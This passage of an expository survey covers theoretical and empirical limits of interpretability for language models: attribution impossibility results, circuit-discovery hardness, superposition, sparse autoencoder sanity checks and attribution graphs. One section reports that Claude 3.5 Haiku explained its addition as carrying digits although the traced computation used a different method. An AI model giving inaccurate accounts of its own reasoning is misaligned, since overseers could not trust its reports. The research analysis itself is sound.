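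Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover partial faithfulness. A construction in their appendix suggests how much this could matter. It starts with a simple probability distribution over replies and moves a tiny amount of probability onto one reply with enormous Kolmogorov complexity. A complete description of the altered distribution must also be enormous, because it could be used to find the reply whose probability had gone up. But the simple distribution still predicts replies almost perfectly. Suzuki and Wang use the construction to show that the complexity of the environment's probability distribution would have been the wrong measure for their theorem. It also means that a model could need an enormous explanation for complete faithfulness even though a single line would be almost perfectly faithful. It is unknown whether real language models are anything like this,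 so the theorem doesn't establish how good a short explanation could be.

### Scores for parts of the input

A user may want to know only whether a higher credit score would improve their chance of a loan, rather than everything the model does. Feature attribution methods, which score each part of the input for its contribution to the output, are a common way of answering such questions. A "feature" here is a part of the input, such as a credit score, and not something inside the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail completely to answer these questions.

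Both methods are *complete*, which here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the score for feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline. They are also *linear*. If the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the same score that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

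The problem arises even in a model with a single input, such as a credit score. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval and the baseline applicant 20%. Completeness requires the credit score's attribution to equal the difference, 0.4. But between the two applicants' scores, the model's output could have risen steadily, or it could have risen to 80% and then started to fall. In the second case, a slightly higher credit score would reduce the applicant's chances, yet the attribution would still be 0.4. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because one can construct the same ambiguity for each feature separately.

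Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature near $x$" and "it falls". They measure how often the user correctly accepts the first hypothesis and how often the user correctly rejects it, in each case for the model that gives the lowest rate. Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives rates that add up to 1. Their theorem implies that no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee a higher total.

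The theorem covers only how the output changes as one feature varies over a small range near one input. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to bend in many places, which includes neural networks but not linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous inputs and say the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. In the erasure tests used for text, a researcher either keeps or deletes each word, which allows only two values, so the theorem does not apply directly to those tests.

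Because the guarantee has to hold for every model, including the most awkward, the result may be too pessimistic about typical ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the methods give wrong answers with significant probability on average over a family of polynomial models, and they find failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. The problem therefore extends beyond contrived cases, though these experiments do not establish how often it occurs in language models.

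*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for much simpler models. It proves that scores for individual features cannot represent even some very simple functions when the features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead. In the review that called a film "boring and tedious", the two words would share one score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a cruder method. To learn what happens when a credit score goes up, users would raise the score and run the model again, as many times as the question requires. This works well for precise questions about behaviour, but it does not reveal what inside the model produced that behaviour. For that, researchers need to study the model's circuits.

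### The difficulty of finding circuits

To show that finding circuits is hard, one has to prove that no fast method exists. The number of possibilities is not enough to prove this. Llama's 5,120 attention heads have far too many subsets to try them all, but the number of routes between two cities is also astronomical, and a satellite navigation system can quickly find the shortest one without trying each route.

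Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse interpretability queries, or precisely stated questions about a network's circuits. One query asks for the smallest circuit that is enough to reproduce the network's output, either for one input (the local version) or for all inputs (the global version). Some of the proofs that these queries are hard to answer rely on a problem called CLIQUE, which asks whether a list of people contains a group of a given size who all know each other. These proofs translate each instance of CLIQUE into a question about a specially built network. A fast method for answering that question about every network would therefore also solve CLIQUE quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

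*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports a proof that understanding circuits is hard even when an approximate answer, such as a circuit that is nearly the smallest, would be enough. The difficulty remains after removing many of the practical obstacles researchers face, and being able to read and alter every number in a network doesn't remove it.

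These are also worst-case results. The network that encodes a CLIQUE puzzle is built to make the search hard, and a network trained on text may have a structure that is easier to search. Researchers do find plausible circuits in trained models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that repeatedly prunes connections and keeps those that matter for a given task. The test used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Every attention head ACDC recovered belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had already identified.

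This is good evidence that a rule of thumb can find relevant parts of a small model, but it doesn't show that ACDC found the smallest circuit. If either of two connections is enough, for example, a method that prunes one at a time may keep whichever it happens to test last. Success on one well-studied task also doesn't show that trained networks are generally easy to analyse. No theorem shows whether the typical case is easy or hard, so the hardness results rule out a guarantee for all networks but leave open how well ACDC and its successors will do on the networks people use.

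Checking a known circuit is a more modest task than finding the smallest one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes work by Hadad and colleagues that uses formal verification to certify that a given circuit remains faithful when the input changes slightly. Such a guarantee covers one circuit and a limited range of inputs, and does not require the circuit to be minimal.

### Would an explained model be an expert system?

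Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to reach a much stronger conclusion without any of this machinery. For a proof by contradiction, Cheng assumes that someone could fully explain a language model, and takes this to mean that a set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on all inputs. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s, for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as "if this, then that". But expert systems are weaker than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the language model does, which contradicts the assumption. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture.

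The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The step from rules to expert systems counts every possible set of readable rules as an expert system, but the evidence that expert systems are weak comes only from the ones people managed to write. Those systems failed partly because specialists could not put what they knew into words, which is consistent with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Their failure shows that interviewing specialists is a poor way to get the rules, but not that the rules don't exist or that nobody could extract them from a trained network.

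"Human-readable" is similarly ambiguous. If it means that a person can read each rule, then the network's own arithmetic qualifies, and those rules are exactly as capable as the language model, so the premise that human-readable rules are weaker is false. If it means that a person can take in the whole set, the premise may well be true, but the history of expert systems is not enough to prove it. A proof would need something like Suzuki and Wang's theorem, along with their unproven hypothesis that no short program writes good text. The two arguments rely on much the same history.

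Even if the proof worked, it would show only that no set of readable rules covers everything a model does. It would not show that the valuable part and the unexplainable part are the same. For example, a model can usefully work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues could explain much of how it does this.

Cheng also argues that language models could not help to explain themselves or one another. Cheng takes Gödel's incompleteness theorem to establish that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within, so a model could not explain itself. But the theorem is about which arithmetical statements a formal system can prove, and it does not stop a program from containing a complete description of itself. Some programs, for example, print their own source code. Cheng objects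 to using a larger model to explain a smaller one because somebody would then have to explain the larger model. That would be necessary if researchers had to accept the larger model's explanation unchecked, but they can test it by intervening on the smaller model, without understanding how the larger model produced it.

Cheng also argues that any description of a network must lose information, because language and logic are discrete while a network is a continuous system in which everything affects everything else. But discrete symbols can describe some continuous things exactly. For example, the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ captures every point on a circle. A better argument, which again concerns complexity, is that networks may have no description as neat as that. Cheng still sees value in interpretability research, and recommends using it to reduce the most dangerous blind spots instead of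 pursuing a complete explanation.

### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, formulate nearly the opposite view, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided the system belongs to a suitable class. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. To do so, people may need a lot of time, good explanations, and tools that extend their memory and attention.

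The principle would be false if there were alien concepts, which affect a machine's behaviour but which no explanation could make intelligible to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ for those people understand. Some concepts in $C_M$ but outside $C_H$ may only be unfamiliar, and people could learn them with effort. The rest are alien. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability would fail however good its tools became.

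Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and acknowledge that they offer no argument for its truth. They say the field needs it, since there would be little point in trying to understand models whose important parts nobody could understand. That is a reason to hope the principle is true, or to investigate it, but not to believe it. They note that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and suggest that there may likewise be minds able to understand any mind in the same class. But they have not defined the class, and they leave open how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. Until somebody settles these points, an optimist can explain away almost any failure by saying that the unexplained behaviour was unimportant or that the explanation needed more time.

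Explanatory Optimism contradicts Cheng's view that the valuable capabilities are the ones people cannot capture, but it is compatible with Suzuki and Wang's theorem. The theorem limits how short a complete explanation can be, not whether people can understand its parts. A model might use only familiar concepts but combine so many of them in so many ways that no short account could cover everything it does.

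## Internal parts that do not match human concepts

Researchers have to find the concepts a model uses before they can judge whether people can understand them. Single neurons are the obvious place to look, but a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, examined a random sample of 50 neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. If each neuron responded to only one concept, such as Texas or plural nouns, people could label every neuron and read the model's computation as a series of familiar ideas.

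A polysemantic neuron is hard to use in an explanation. Suppose a neuron responds to both Texas and rental contracts. Its activation on a prompt about a lease in Dallas would not show which of the two mattered, and switching it off would disrupt the model's handling of both.

### Superposition

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as the reason so few neurons stand for a single concept. Text involves far more features than a network has dimensions, but only a few features matter at any one word, so a network can represent each feature as its own, overlapping direction. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation.

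A toy network with three features and only two dimensions shows how this works. The input $x$ has one number per feature, 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't. A matrix $W$ squeezes the three numbers into two, and its transpose $W^\top$ expands them back into three:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, all zero in this example. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Let the three directions have length 1 and point 120° apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. The cosine of 120° is $-\tfrac12$, so

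$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If only the first feature is active, the multiplication gives $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving $(1, 0, 0)$, which is the input. If the first two features are active together, the multiplication gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$ and the output is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which has the right features active but at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the output is zero.

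Whether overlap is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is independently active with probability $p$, overlapping the three features gives an expected squared error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$, compared with $p$ for a network that stores two features perfectly and drops the third. For features that are active 1% of the time, overlap makes the error about 66 times smaller, and it gives the smaller error until $p$ reaches about 0.46. Most features of text are rare, so training should favour overlap.

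The same example shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. Suppose the first feature points along the first of the two dimensions. The first number in the squeezed vector is then 1 when that feature is active and $-\tfrac12$ when either of the others is. That number therefore responds to all three features.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about real models, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check it against. The design of the network also affects how easy its neurons are to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary of older work, describes a change to the activation function that raised the share of MLP neurons whose meaning was easy to see from 35% to 60%. The change may also have made other features harder to find.

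### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find the directions. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose vectors contain 2,304 numbers. Each autoencoder had a list of 73,728 directions, 32 for every dimension. It processes an activation $x$ in two steps:

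$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder calculates $z$, the strength of each learned feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\big]$$

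where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the strengths. The second term pushes most strengths to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Some newer designs fix the number of active features directly. Korznikov and colleagues tried averages between 80 and 320 per token.

Ideally, the active features would then correspond to concepts. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the activation at the word "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C". Researchers don't have to choose these concepts in advance, so the method could reveal ones they hadn't thought of.

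The learned features come without names, so Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label them. They gave it up to 15 passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and guessed which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. Half of them did. For one type of autoencoder, the guesses were right 90% of the time on average.

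A label of this kind describes when a feature is active but not what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore calculated which output words each feature would make more likely. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models favoured a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". That share depends on cut-offs they chose after inspecting examples, but these features did affect the output. In 88–100% of pairs, switching off such a feature changed the score of its main word more than switching off a comparable feature without a coherent group did.

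The remaining features may still do something useful. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change which earlier words an attention head attends to, even if the feature isn't tied to any word. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) criticises labelling more generally for assuming that every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits into a few words.

### Dark matter

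One of the better autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' tests accounted for 85% of the variance in the model's activations. The other 15% contains more than noise. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes a test in which Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$ using a linear formula. Random noise would be unpredictable, but the formula predicted a large part of the error. This suggests that the activations contain many features, known as dark matter, that are missing from the autoencoder's list.

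Even a very long list of features can miss concepts that the model can use. O'Neill and colleagues mention that Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had a feature for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Autoencoders work better when trained on a narrower subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained some on 195,000 medical questions and answers, and these explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones with equally long lists of features. They also found specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis, which could help someone studying how a model makes diagnoses. But the result implies that a general account of the model would need either many specialised lists or one far longer than researchers use now.

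### Features that depend on the settings

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how researchers set it up, which suggests that it does not simply discover features already in the model. When given a longer list of features to fill, it often replaces one general feature with several specific ones, an effect called feature splitting. A related problem is absorption. Suppose there is a feature for cities and another for Paris. The autoencoder can use fewer active features by building "city" into the Paris feature, and the city feature then stays inactive on the word "Paris". Anyone who relied on the city feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not treated Paris as a city.

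The wind-turbine example shows why a sparsity penalty can produce such combinations. When the first two features are active, the activation is the sum of their directions, which also has length 1. An autoencoder with the three correct directions needs two strengths of 1 to rebuild it, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If its list also contained the combined direction, one strength of 1 would be enough, at a penalty of $\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the one with the invented feature has the lower penalty. O'Neill and colleagues credit the general argument to Till (2024), and say that newer designs have reduced the problem.

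Autoencoders trained on the same model and text learn substantially different features when they start from different random numbers, according to a finding by Paulo and Belrose cited by O'Neill and colleagues. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give figures for transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but use a learned list of features to imitate a whole MLP. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a strong match in another training run. In one with a million features, only 22,000 did, or about 2%. The matched features were active more often than the others, but in the largest transcoder they accounted for only 14% of all activations.

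The unmatched features may still be real, because two runs could each find a different part of a much larger set of real features. But researchers can't assume that the list from a single run is the model's own set of concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a more serious problem with allowing too few features to be active. They built artificial activations from five known features, with two active on average. An autoencoder set to use two active features learned all five correctly. They then started another at the correct answer but set the number to 1.8, and training moved it away. One of the five features tended to occur with each of the others, and training mixed some of it into the other four.

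Mixing features improves the reconstruction when the limit on active entries is too low to represent every feature present. If two features usually occur together and only one entry may be active, an entry that points partly towards both gives a better reconstruction than an entry for either alone. Features that rarely occur together are also mixed, but an entry for one includes a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an entry for French poetry might include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

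In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the autoencoder's number of active features to 5. The trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one containing the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by reconstruction error, which here would have led them to reject the correct one. On two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features were most useful for detecting known concepts when about 200 were active per token. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100. The right number for a real model is still uncertain, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their method is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one.

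The units in which researchers express the activations also affect which directions training finds. If they multiply one direction by 100 and leave another alone, an error in the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second, so training concentrates on the first. Xiao and Wilson (2026) tested this in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, using artificial data with 16 known directions. Undoing the enlargement raised the match between learned and true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 for one dataset, where 1 is perfect, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 for another. Both versions contained the same information. The better choice depended on how the data had arisen, which researchers don't know for a language model.

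Some concepts may have no correct list of single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent some concepts on a circle. A circle would suit the days of the week, since Monday follows Sunday. But a circle has two dimensions, so an autoencoder has to cover it with several directions. Someone reading the list of directions would find a few entries about days of the week and could easily miss that the model keeps them in order.

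### Sanity checks

A list of features can look convincing despite these problems, so researchers have begun to check whether a bad list would look just as convincing. Korznikov and colleagues first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. They set each design to the correct number of total and active features. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding just 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the rest found 7–9%, nearly all among the most common.

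Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders on real models with deliberately handicapped versions. In one version, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder was random and fixed, which largely determined when each feature would be active. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had found real features, the handicapped versions should have done much worse.

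The best handicapped autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on three tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on labelling, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept, such as sentiment or profession, from a single feature. On targeted editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. In that test, researchers change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there.

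Most of the closest matches came from the soft-frozen version, which could still have learned a great deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but this still lets a direction reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with fully fixed parts usually did worse. With fixed directions, for example, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62.

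The concept detection result is harder to dismiss. With 225 features active, an autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary one. The test picks whichever feature best separates examples of a concept from other text, and among tens of thousands of features, some will separate them well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

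Heap and colleagues made a similar check in 2025 by changing the model instead of the autoencoder. They reported that sparse autoencoders can also "interpret" untrained transformers with random parameters. Such a network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still differ from word to word because its inputs do. A feature that responds only to "dog" may therefore reflect only the input text, so an easily labelled feature is not enough to show that the model learned a concept in training.

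The tests have other faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. The study scored the same autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked how other autoencoders' scores changed during training, and compared scores with the known correct answers on artificial data. Two of the tests, which switch off features and measure the effect on separate concept detectors, did badly. On some settings their scores got worse during training, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder was better than a trained one.

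Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished similar autoencoders. Four of these measure reconstruction, and an autoencoder can reconstruct well with the wrong features, as the artificial data had already shown. Noise also weakens some of the negative results. Chanin tested a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and found that two single scores for concept detection had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. A gap of 0.03 between ordinary and handicapped autoencoders could therefore be a real advantage that is too small for the test to confirm.

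### The case for single neurons

These difficulties have led some researchers back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does", not "do", even though "managers" is closer. To test a set of neurons, they fixed all the others at their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. A set of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) gives the model's total as 458,752 neurons.

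Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method of scoring each neuron's influence, the circuits were as small as those built from autoencoder features. They also found small groups of neurons that connect a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. Lindsey and colleagues had shown the same kind of step, from Dallas to Texas, using learned features.

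The neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily have clear meanings. The test sentences differed mainly in whether the subject was singular or plural. A neuron that responded to both plural subjects and rental contracts would have seemed to respond only to plural subjects, because none of the sentences mentioned contracts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that each neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features, but its weaker activations were more mixed. This helps reconcile the older and newer evidence, since whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends partly on how much of its activity one includes.

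They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only the copies recur from one training run to the next. Their counts support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. Copies made up 78% of the features that recurred in the transcoder with 32,000 features, but only 48% in the one with a million.

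The earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to show the opposite. For 82% of the autoencoder features sampled, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. But that autoencoder reconstructed the residual stream, which combines the output of many layers, whereas a transcoder approximates one MLP. A feature spread over several layers would not match any single neuron.

Sparse autoencoders have a poor record for controlling models. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that even simple methods were better at steering, which means changing a model's activations or instructions so that it writes about a chosen concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that badly chosen sparsity settings are partly to blame, because they can produce features that mix several concepts, and steering with such a feature affects all of those concepts at once.

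Learned features do have an advantage over neurons for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the feature or neuron that best detected each. The passage that activated that feature or neuron most strongly contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features, but almost never for neurons. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, did better at 20.1%, perhaps because the model has many more of them. Neurons may therefore be enough for following a common grammatical rule through the late layers, but researchers who want to find rare phrases or study the early layers still have reason to use learned features.

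## Computations spread over many parallel routes

Even a correct list of a model's features would not explain an answer, because it would not show how the features combine to produce it. In the cases researchers have traced most closely, the features combine in ways few programmers would have chosen. The model runs several partial calculations in parallel, and their combined results determine the answer.

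### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram, computed for one prompt, of which internal features influenced which others and the output. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a transcoder, the relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a model's MLPs. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one:

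$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of the features there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero.

Swapping the MLPs for their imitations gives a rough copy of the original model, called a replacement model. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add the difference between each imitated output and the real one, and they freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine which positions each head draws on) at their values from the original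 run. These corrections guarantee exactly the original output, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which are called error nodes. An error node can influence other nodes, but nothing leads into it, so the trail stops there. Freezing attention makes the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ a simple product,

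$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed weight for that prompt. A target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. If three edges carry 4, 1 and −2, the input is 3, and the feature is active if its threshold is lower than that.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. A completeness score measures roughly what share of the important nodes' inputs the remaining features account for. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The researchers then group related features by hand. In the acronym example, they could group three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered was that the word starts with D. Finally, they test the resulting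 explanation by intervening on the original model.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some of the active features respond only to the rough size of the numbers, one near 36 and the other near 60, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Others respond only to the last digits. One of these is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two sum features lead to the answer 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

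The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries instead of going straight from the two numbers to their sum. Before the threshold applies, a feature's input is just a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, $h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)$. It follows that

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

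A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both cases on the left. But then at least one case on the right, where the sums are 4 and 6, would also exceed the threshold. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table entries provide.

The interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The two routes seem to be separate, but the account is not precise enough to predict every digit.

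The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year. The right answer is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model apparently reuses one small piece of arithmetic wherever it helps, even where a reader would not notice any addition.

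When asked how it got 95, Claude described a quite different method. It wrote that it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation too and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through changes to its parameters that made correct answers more likely.

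Barez and colleagues classify this as a failure of completeness, because the report leaves out the table entries, and describe reports of this type as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous here. The model did use the last digits, but its report also describes carrying a one and adding the tens, where the graph shows a rough estimate. The graph is incomplete, so there could be a carrying step somewhere else, but there is no evidence for one.

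### Modular addition on a circle

Researchers can get much closer to a full explanation when the network is tiny and does only one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, which a programmer could do in one line of code. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

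The network does it with trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, as if marking it on a dial with 113 positions, and adds the angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k / 113$, and the network represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Let $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ be the angles of the two numbers. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them according to the standard identities

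$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The score for each possible answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over several frequencies. For the correct answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1.

A single frequency would separate the candidates poorly. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one has a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network uses five frequencies as parallel routes, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

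The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong, because Nanda and colleagues could replace 433 of the network's 512 neurons with their formulas. This raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, by only 3% and did not change its accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed the network's performance. Keeping only those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

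The explanation also accounted for a puzzling delayed jump in accuracy, known as grokking. The network saw only 30% of the possible sums in training and soon got those right, but it failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them shot up. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the trigonometric method had been building up gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

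Later research found that some networks add differently. According to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it from this method, the "Clock", to another, the "Pizza". Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these seemingly different methods share an algorithm at a more abstract level. The trigonometric method also occurs outside transformers that read symbols. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network that generates images of the answers uses the same identities.

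Modular multiplication looked much messier, with every frequency present, and earlier researchers concluded that networks multiply by a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical tool those researchers used. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which leaves a remainder of 5. When the network is analysed in terms of these exponents, its neurons fall into neat groups and its method is the familiar one of adding on a circle. Some of what looks incomprehensible in larger models could also be a simple procedure that researchers are describing in the wrong terms, although nobody can tell in advance which parts are.

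### Arithmetic by many partial rules

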